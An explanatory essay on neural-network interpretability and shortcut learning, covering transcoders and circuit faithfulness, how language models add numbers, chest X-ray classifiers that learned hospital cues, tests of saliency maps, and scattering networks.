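The true layer and the transcoder give different outputs when the input changes slightly. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.8 while x₂ and x₃ stay at 1, the true layer outputs (0.8, 1, 1) in the first three dimensions. If only the transcoder's unit for p is active, it contributes ReLU(2.8 − 2) = 0.8 to each of these dimensions, so the transcoder outputs (0.8, 0.8, 0.8).

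The Jacobian of a layer is the table of these local slopes, showing how much each output changes for a small change in each input. Near p, the tables for the first three dimensions are:

| | True layer: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two tables to the quantity that training reduces. In this example the squared difference is 6, because six entries differ by 1. Computing whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation for a large layer, but multiplying both by a random vector and comparing the results is enough. If the vector's three entries are each randomly 1 or −1, the squared difference between the results is 12 for two of the eight possible vectors and 4 for the other six, which averages 6.

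With this term added, the unit for p disappeared, although the ordinary units for the first three dimensions remained slightly inaccurate. Olah's more general reason for comparing slopes is that reordering or rescaling a layer's units changes its weights but not its slopes. In a ReLU layer, the slopes come from the products of the active units' input and output weights, like the product of 6 in the first section's table.

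He describes two limits. First, the transcoder can get around the penalty on activations by using units with large weights and very negative biases. A unit that computes ReLU(100x − 99.9) has an activation of only 0.1 at x = 1, so its penalty is small, but its slope there is 100. A penalty closer to a count of active units helps. Second, an exact match may be undesirable, though nobody has said how close the match should be. If a layer spreads one feature over ten units that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains small slopes that are by-products of this sharing. A transcoder that copied them all would reproduce the clutter that researchers wanted to remove.

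Slopes also cannot distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function everywhere. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2 ReLU(x) − x have the same slope at every x except 0, where neither has one, so either would pass Jacobian matching as a copy of the other. Jacobian matching compares functions more strictly near the data, so it guards well against memorised points, but it does not fully test faithfulness. Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and compares it to results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

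### Skipping a step in the middle

Cross-layer transcoders are not limited to one layer at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Anthropic's language models. Every layer in a transformer reads from a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that list. Each unit in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later nonlinear layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the method to image models.

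Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter. Several layers often strengthen the same feature in turn, which separate transcoders show as a chain. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen units, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw units for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another in the separate transcoders, which the cross-layer version did not show. They acknowledge that if the model really relies on this reinforcement, the shorter circuit is unfaithful.

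*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a network whose steps are known. The researchers set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Either e or f is 1 if a and b differ, and either g or h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer has one unit, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

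The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, with 32 units available for each layer, on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it did so using only eight first-layer units and no second-layer units. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Separate transcoders for the two layers were just as accurate, and their second-layer units read e, f, g and h, as the real unit does.

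A simplified version of the shortcut replaces two steps with one. ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen. Three similar units cover the other true cases. On (1, −1, 1, −1), the original network activates e, g and i, but the shortcut needs only one unit, which can write to both layers.

Writing to an additional layer adds little to the usual penalty, which depends on the combined length of everything a unit writes. A unit that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, whereas the lengths for four separate units, one for each layer, would total 4. The researchers argue that this pushes the transcoder to do as much as possible in its early units.

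Deleting i from the original network removes the answer, even though the transcoder has no active unit in that layer. By the standard used for the network with a spare unit, the transcoder's circuit therefore misdescribes how the network gets its answer.

The evidence from real language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, completes a standard software licence with "sell" after a list of verbs such as "publish" and "distribute". The cross-layer circuit suggested that the model had simply memorised the text, but separate transcoders also showed units for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those units changed the prediction to "selling",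 and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

This favours the second account, because a unit used only for memorised text should not work on an invented licence. However, the researchers accept that they cannot rule out the opposite error, where the separate transcoders added a step the model does not perform.

In the online discussion of the experiment, one reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network gave different answers, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions. The simplified shortcut does fail in this way on (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), which is outside the 16 inputs. The network gives e = 2 and i = 1, but all four shortcut units give 0. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct predictions on new inputs. Two models could agree on every input while working differently, for example if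 one multiplied by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole function, and asked whether the missing step mattered. Lange answered that a transcoder is meant to show how the original network solved the task. The researchers had also suggested penalising what a unit writes to each layer separately, so that the penalty would no longer favour units that write to many layers. A third commenter had tried this on a Qwen 3 model and saw little change in how active units were spread over the layers. This was only one informal trial, but it suggests that the penalty's bias may not be the whole explanation.

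*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examines a circuit that others had already studied. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a later year, and earlier work had found individual units that favour years after the one given. Goodfire found related units with a cross-layer transcoder, but some were much narrower. One affected the predicted year only when the first year ended in 11. Such units look more like entries in a lookup table than a comparison of two numbers. This narrowness may be partly because Goodfire chose all the units using a single prompt about 1711.

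### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million units to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They found parallel paths, one of which computes the last digit. In that path, a unit that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds into units for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the answer, going from "about 36" and "about 60" to "about 92". If "about 92" covers 88 to 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

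The unit for 6 and 9 is an intermediate step, and a short argument shows why some such step is necessary. Before ReLU, a unit that receives the two numbers separately adds one term for the first number, u, to one for the second, v. Therefore

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right is positive. The unit must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5, so no unit of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. But the argument applies to both the model and the transcoder, so it doesn't show that they use the same intermediate steps.

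For a single prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in, which makes its output match the model's exactly. Because the added errors guarantee this match, it is no evidence for the circuit, so they test the circuit by reversing the activations of chosen transcoder units and injecting the result into the model.

| Units reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakened, the estimate of size stayed mostly intact, and the answer became 98 |
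| Second number ends in 9 | The answer became 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakened, and the last-digit path did not |
| Adding 6 and 9 | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |

The researchers warn against reading much into these numbers. The first result, 98, ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give, but by the same logic the second should have been 92. The separation between the paths is better evidence. In further work, Anthropic's researchers found the unit for 6 and 9 active in texts with no explicit sum. For example, the model predicted the year 1995 for volume 36 of a journal, which fits a count starting from 1959. Replacing the unit with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

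These interventions test the circuit only coarsely, because the researchers usually changed several units at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In a broader check, the influence of one unit on another in the circuit correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first unit. A change also had fairly similar effects in the transcoder and the model one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

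The researchers initially misnamed a unit because they relied only on examples of text. They thought it detected any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding 6 and 9. They found the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and such a complete check is impossible for most things a language model does.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school and a plausible explanation, but the circuit for that answer contained the parallel paths. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

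That conclusion is probably right, but the most memorable interventions do not establish it. The school method of carrying would also give 98 after the 6 is replaced with a 9, because 39 + 59 is 98, and 9 + 9 produces a carry just as 6 + 9 does. The journal example has the same weakness. A cross-layer transcoder might also skip a carry, since it is an intermediate step. A better test would replace the unit for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2, which add up to 3 without a carry. The school method would then give 3 + 30 + 50 = 83, while the parallel paths should give 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3.

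### Waves or rules of thumb

Two earlier studies that did not use transcoders described addition in other language models differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a straight line and four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, fit the activations well. They call this shape a helix and propose that the models add by turning through angles, as in the Clock algorithm.

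| Numbers repeat every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What this gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | It is near 95 |

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran one of the models, GPT-J, on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. So the helix holds most of the information the model needs about each number. They also found a helix for the answer in later layers. This is weaker evidence for the Clock algorithm than the compelling evidence they take it to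 be, because a model could produce a helix for the answer without adding angles, just as networks can find the angle of a modular sum by averaging two points.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers more likely. For 226 − 68, one unit responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Enough of these rules together produce 158, though no single rule does. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce correct answers, and the researchers matched 91% of these units to a rule. A match required an overlap of at least 0.6 between the problems that most activated a unit and those the rule predicts, so many of the names are approximate.

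The disagreement can't come from the choice of models, since both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. It comes partly from the names. If s is the sum, a unit could compute

ReLU(cos(36° × (s − 5)) − 0.9)

This is 0.1 when s ends in 5 and zero for every other whole number, because the cosine is then at most 0.81. One team could call it a wave with a threshold and the other a rule for sums ending in 5, and both would be right. The teams still disagree about whether such units form a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of a more complex mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues found some important units in Claude that waves do not describe, such as those for numbers beginning with 95.

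Ameisen and his co-authors think their results broadly support the heuristics account, and add that the rules build on one another. But a transcoder would tend to find rules even in a model that used waves. A circle stores the last digit as a cosine and a sine, and for most digits both are nonzero. Ten units, one for each digit, store the same information with only one active at a time, which the sparsity penalty favours. Nikankin's team examined the models' own units, so their evidence for rules does not depend on this penalty.

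## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned the wrong cue

Some networks trained to find lung disease in chest X-rays relied partly on recognising where an X-ray came from, which also predicted the diagnosis in the training data.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested it on new images from both, and on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A network could therefore score well by recognising which images came from Mount Sinai and rating them as more likely to show pneumonia.

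The researchers measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A made-up example shows how a classifier can achieve a high AUC by recognising the hospital, without using anything about the lungs. Hospital A has 90 X-rays with pneumonia and 210 without, and hospital B has 10 with and 790 without. The classifier gives every image from A a score of 1 and every image from B a score of 0. A random image with pneumonia comes from A 90% of the time, and a random image without it comes from B 79% of the time, so the classifier ranks 0.9 × 0.79 = 71.1% of such pairs correctly. Another 26.8% are ties, which count half, so the AUC is 0.711 + 0.134 = 0.845. On the real images from Mount Sinai and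 the NIH, sorting by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

| Test images | AUC of the network trained on both hospitals |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored much lower within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital gives no advantage. A network trained only on Mount Sinai's images did almost as well on them, scoring 0.802. So the high score on the pooled images probably came from telling the hospitals apart. The Indiana score is no worse than the single-hospital scores, but it is imprecise because it depends on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

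Zech and his co-authors then varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. Each new training group had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The pattern was similar when the NIH had the higher rate. The rise in the middle column is clear, but the fall in the last column is less certain, again because Indiana had so few cases.

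Another network, trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the token was a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without it. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions. On average, about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

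Training a network for one hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. Another network could tell, with no errors, whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

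### COVID-19 from two collections

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks to find out what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

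Their first dataset imitated the earlier work by combining 408 positive images, taken from scientific publications and websites, with the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech's team had used. The second was meant to be fairer, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals around Valencia in Spain and 96,270 negative images from one hospital in the city. In both datasets, any consistent difference between the positive and negative collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding. He told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school, that methods for correcting weaker associations fail when the association is perfect.

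DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but 0.76 and 0.70 when they tested each network on the other dataset. The networks' lead over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) roughly halved, from about 0.49 to 0.26 and 0.20, though the Allen School's announcement says that accuracy itself fell by half.

The researchers considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts, did no better. The drop also remained when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They checked this because images in scientific publications may show clearer signs of disease than images labelled from laboratory tests.

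The researchers looked for the shortcuts using heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its importance to the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image with a set of reference images and tracks how the output responds as the pixels change from one to the other. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

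Highlighting a corner of an X-ray doesn't show which feature of that corner the classifier uses. DeGrave and his co-authors therefore trained a pair of generative networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The training required that an image converted and then converted back match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. In the resulting counterfactual images, the lungs became cloudier when a negative image was made positive. Cloudier lungs are a real sign of COVID-19, but the markers and the brightness along the image borders changed too. The border changes suggest that the collections differed in how patients stood or how technicians took the picture.

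These images show how the two collections differ, but not necessarily which differences the classifiers use, because the generative networks were trained on the X-rays without using the classifiers. The classifiers did assign most converted images to the new class, but the conversion changed many things at once, so this result doesn't show which change was responsible.

The strongest evidence comes from changing one thing at a time by hand. The table shows the probability of COVID-19 that the network assigned, converted from the log odds that DeGrave and colleagues report.

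| Change to the image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the marker from a positive one | About 1 in a million | About 50% |
| Positive image receives the marker from a negative one | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | About 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

For comparison, they made 1,000 similar changes with random patches of the same size. By their p-values, only four random changes had a larger effect than the real one in the first and third rows, and none did in the second. So the markers and shoulders influence the output, but neither decides it alone. The positive image stayed firmly positive with the wrong marker, so the network must also have used other cues, whether signs of disease or of which collection the image came from.

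A test at another hospital can miss some of these shortcuts. The shoulders sat higher in the positive images of both datasets, so relying on their position would make a network more accurate on both. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals, which would improve their accuracy if more men than women were infected there. DeGrave and his co-authors conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is reasonable, but they did not measure that share directly.

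### When the test score cannot identify the cue

Suppose 100 infected patients all have cloudy lungs and a square marker on their X-rays, while 100 uninfected patients all have clear lungs and a round marker. A network that detects cloudiness would classify all 200 patients correctly, and so would a network that detects square markers.

But some infected people have clear lungs. If 20 of the 100 do, the network that detects cloudiness gets only 90% right, while the network that uses the wrong cue still gets 100%, so training now favours the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, in which the best score on the training data requires the wrong cue, so retraining should produce the same fault. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. They distinguish this from underspecification, in which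 several networks tie for the best score and chance events in training determine which one the engineer gets.

The COVID-19 networks probably suffered from both problems. The data had a structural fault, because the collection an image came from predicted its label better than the lungs could. Markers, borders and shoulders could also each help identify the collection, and the data gave little reason to prefer one to another. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models to account for the variation that randomness in training can produce.

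D'Amour and his co-authors distinguish underspecification from a structural fault by stress-testing copies of a network that score equally on ordinary test data. The stress tests examine behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't measure. If all the copies get worse by the same amount, the fault may be structural. If their scores differ, as those of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated photographs, the training data did not determine how the copies should behave. The researchers found such differences in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They also found that copies with different seeds can learn different shortcuts.

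In the COVID-19 results, the AUC also varied more across repeated training runs on images from the other dataset (standard deviation 0.04 to 0.05) than on images from the dataset used for training (at most 0.006). This difference is only suggestive, because the runs also used different random divisions of the data, and scores close to 1 have little room to vary.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, and the X-ray studies contain an example of each.

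| Stress test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare subgroups | Score each hospital separately | AUC of 0.805 and 0.733, against 0.931 for both together |
| Change the source of the data | Test COVID-19 networks on the other dataset | AUC fell from above 0.99 to 0.76 and 0.70 |
| Change one part of an input | Swap the markers | Probability for a negative image rose to about 50% |

The subgroup test needs no new data. Anyone with the hospital labels could have seen that the network's advantage disappeared within each hospital.

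### What Grad-CAM does and does not locate

Researchers often offer a heatmap as evidence that a medical network uses the right part of an image. A common method is Grad-CAM, which takes three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the activations of the last convolutional layer, which form one map for each channel.
2. For each channel, calculate how much the label's score would rise if the activations rose slightly, averaged over all positions. This average is the channel's weight.
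3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, replace negative values with zero and stretch the result over the image.

For example, one channel might have an activation of 6 over the lungs and 0 in the corner, with a weight of 0.5. Another might have 0 over the lungs and 8 in the corner, with a weight of 0.25. The Grad-CAM heatmap is then 3 over the lungs and 2 in the corner. These values would be the same whether the first channel responds to cloudy patches or to image sharpness, because Grad-CAM uses a channel's activations and its effect on the score, but not the operation that produced the activations. Even the location is approximate, because each position in the last layer depends on a wide area of the image.

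Cues that identify the hospital can appear across an X-ray, not only in the corners. Most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the NIH as its source. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The tests found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A classifier that relied on sharpness could easily produce a heatmap centred on the lungs, because they contain plenty of fine detail.

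*Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* describes a network whose overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91.8% for a radiologist. According to the captions of its Grad-CAM pictures, the model "is paying attention to relevant locations of the image". The pictures may well support this, but they can't show that the network detected disease in those locations. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* summarises a study by Bassi and Attux in which this distinction mattered. Their network first isolated the lungs, and its heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but the researchers still found that the dataset was biased.

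Rizzo and colleagues would call the heatmap evidence and "the network has found the infection" an interpretation. They warn that people tend to choose interpretations the way they explain one another's behaviour, by assuming beliefs and intentions. A heatmap that highlights the lungs doesn't justify assuming that the network is detecting disease, though the assumption is natural because a radiologist who looks at the lungs is usually looking for disease.

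### Explanations of untrained networks

A heatmap can also look convincing when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They made a similar comparison with networks trained on shuffled labels. If a heatmap hardly changes in these tests, it reveals little about what the network learned. Some methods failed, but Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed.

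Researchers have since disputed how much the tests prove. A heatmap can stay similar after the weights are randomised even when the method that produced it is sound. If a picture shows a white digit on a black background, the digit may be the only thing that any network can respond to, trained or not. Randomising only the last few layers also leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers' strongest activations still dominate the output, an accurate heatmap should change only partly. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a method is faithful, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

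*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports the same problem in methods other than heatmaps, including sparse autoencoders and circuits. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 regions and a 5% threshold, about 50 would appear to respond by chance even if none did.

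The paper's own experiments use BERT, a language model. For each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using only the layer's activations. The probes did much better than guessing, which might suggest that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

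p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If four of the 100 copies match the trained network, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. For film reviews, no layer of the trained network was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word, and random layers can pass it on. Finding it in a trained layer therefore doesn't show that the layer computed it.

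For a heatmap, the paper suggests scoring how closely the importance assigned to each part of the image matches the effect of changing that part. DeGrave and colleagues used the same formula for p, but they compared the marker with random patches, which tests whether the marker matters more than other parts of the image. Comparing the network with random networks instead tests whether an explanation depends on training at all.

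Neither comparison can distinguish a sign of disease from a sign of the hospital. A network that relies on markers learned to do so in training, so an accurate heatmap of it would pass a test against random weights. It would be better to compare its heatmaps with those of a second network trained to recognise the hospital. If the two sets look alike, they are poor evidence that the first network detects pneumonia. This comparison is possible with Zech's data but not with the COVID-19 datasets, where all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so a network trained to recognise the collection would have the same training labels as one trained to detect COVID-19.

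The Dead Salmons paper calls testing against random networks a low bar. It also recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, report how uncertain it is, and report all the explanations when several fit equally well. This would help with the XOR networks, where many circuits pass the same test. For the COVID-19 networks, better data is more urgent. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images the same way as the images doctors will use the network on. They also suggest training networks to rate the visible signs of disease instead of predicting whether the patient is infected. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that checks large collections before training and flags images for people to review. It notes that shortcut learning is not exclusive to COVID-19 and that more data does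 not necessarily help.

### What a doctor can conclude from a heatmap

A heatmap over the lungs is some evidence that a classifier relies on disease, but a heatmap over a marker is stronger evidence that it doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all classifiers rely on disease and produce heatmaps centred on the lungs for 90% of images. The other half rely on which hospital the image came from and produce such heatmaps for 60% of images. One heatmap centred on the lungs then raises the probability that a classifier relies on disease from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, while one centred elsewhere lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

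More heatmaps over the lungs may not help much, because a classifier that relies on sharpness could produce them for many patients. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, but problems become clear only over many images.

A doctor can still use a heatmap as a suggestion of where to look. If she finds signs of infection there, her own reading of the X-ray is the evidence. A matching output from the network adds less than a colleague's agreement would, because it may have been based on something other than those signs. DeGrave gives the example of a network that classifies a patient as elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. The association may be real, but a doctor who has already considered the patient's age would count age twice if she took the network's output as a finding about the lungs.

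Rizzo and his co-authors argue that nobody should deploy even a very accurate network of this kind without a way to explain it, and DeGrave and colleagues call explanation methods a prerequisite for clinical use. This advice is good only if someone tests the explanations, as DeGrave's team did by swapping markers. An untested heatmap could satisfy the requirement and give doctors more confidence in a network that relies on the wrong cue. The COVID-19 networks seem to have put few patients at risk. In 2021 DeGrave thought their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed one of them, possibly only for research.

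Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that both a heatmap and a test at another hospital could miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH images with this diagnosis show the tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and score well wherever doctors use the same treatment. Its heatmap would highlight the chest, as a doctor would expect. But in an emergency department, it might miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have not been treated and do not yet have a tube.

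## Image networks built from operations chosen in advance

The chest X-ray classifiers could learn any cue that predicted the label, and researchers had to find out afterwards which cues they had learned. Before training, engineers can instead restrict a layer to an operation they have chosen. For images, a well-studied example is the scattering network, which *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) applied to handwritten digits and textures. Each layer filters the image with fixed wavelets, takes a modulus and averages the result. Training adjusts only the classifier that receives the final numbers.

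### What one layer keeps and discards

The network's filters are rotated and stretched copies of a single wavelet, so each filter responds to stripes or edges of one width and direction. At every position, each filter gives two numbers, a and b, from two waves a quarter of a cycle apart. The modulus is the length of this pair, √(a² + b²).

A simple filter for a row of pixels illustrates what this achieves. At position n, let a = (x(n) − x(n + 2))/2 and b = (x(n − 1) − x(n + 1))/2, where x(n) is the value of pixel n. The table shows the results for a repeating signal and for the same signal moved one pixel to the right.

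| | Original signal | Moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 |
| a | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 |
| b | 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Modulus | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Filtering alone loses almost no information, because the full set of wavelets and a blurred copy of the image together cover nearly every frequency. But the filtered output moves when the image moves, and averaging it would give zero, since a wavelet's weights sum to zero. The modulus keeps the strength of the stripes and discards their phase, which is their position within a cycle. Averaging then keeps the mean strength over a window and discards the variation inside it.

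Bruna and Mallat chose the modulus because they wanted a nonlinear step that commutes with deformations of the image, preserves its total energy and never increases the distance between two images. Under a mild smoothness condition, only the modulus meets these requirements, up to a constant factor.

The next layer recovers much of what averaging removes. Suppose one picture has stripes of strength 1 everywhere, and another has stripes of strength 2 in the left half and none in the right. Both have an average strength of 1. The next layer filters the strengths with a wider wavelet before averaging, so it detects no variation in the first picture and a large variation in the second. Bruna and Mallat give a real example of two textures with the same Fourier power spectrum that only the second layer could separate.

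They also measured how the energy of ordinary photographs, meaning the sum of their squared values, is divided among the layers.

| Width of the averaging window | Blurred image | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 76.3% | 21.9% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 32 pixels | 44.6% | 45.3% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| 128 pixels | 0% | 73.4% | 22.0% | 3.6% |

A wider window makes the output less sensitive to shifts but leaves more information for the deeper layers to recover. Two or three layers are usually enough.

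Every number in a scattering network therefore has an exact description, such as "how much the strength of fine vertical stripes varies from left to right at a coarser scale". Slightly stretching or bending the image provably changes the output by at most an amount proportional to the distortion. The network still needs to respond to bending, because enough of it turns a handwritten 1 into a 7.

*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, a 2026 theory paper, lists applications to medical data, financial time series and astrophysics. But fixed operations are not enough for photographs of everyday objects.

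### One learned step, with and without a name

ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A scattering network removes differences caused by small shifts and deformations, but objects in the same category also differ in structure and appear against cluttered backgrounds. An earlier team had raised accuracy to the level of AlexNet by putting three learned layers between the scattering transform and the classifier, but nobody could describe mathematically what those layers did.

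Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, replaced them with an operation that has a name, sparse coding. If β is the list of scattering values at one position, the network looks for a list α of non-negative strengths that minimises

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The columns of the dictionary D are learned patterns. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of β, and the second penalises using too many patterns. Gorton's sparse autoencoders make a similar trade-off, but they are used to describe a network that has already been trained, while here the code α is part of the network's own calculation. Twelve layers that share a matrix find α by repeated correction.

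The table shows how often the right category was among the network's five best guesses.

| What comes between the scattering transform and the classifier | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.3% |
| Three unrestricted layers | 79.6% |
| Sparse coding with one dictionary | 81.0% |
| The same layers with a second matrix free to vary | 83.7% |

A single learned dictionary was enough to beat AlexNet, which scored 79.1%. The team also checked that the twelve layers compute a sparse code. Their theorem guarantees this only if a measure of overlap between patterns is below 0.5, and for the learned dictionary it was about 60. But the layers' output had a relative squared error of only 0.02 compared with the exact solution, and this measurement, rather than the theorem, justifies calling the output a sparse code.

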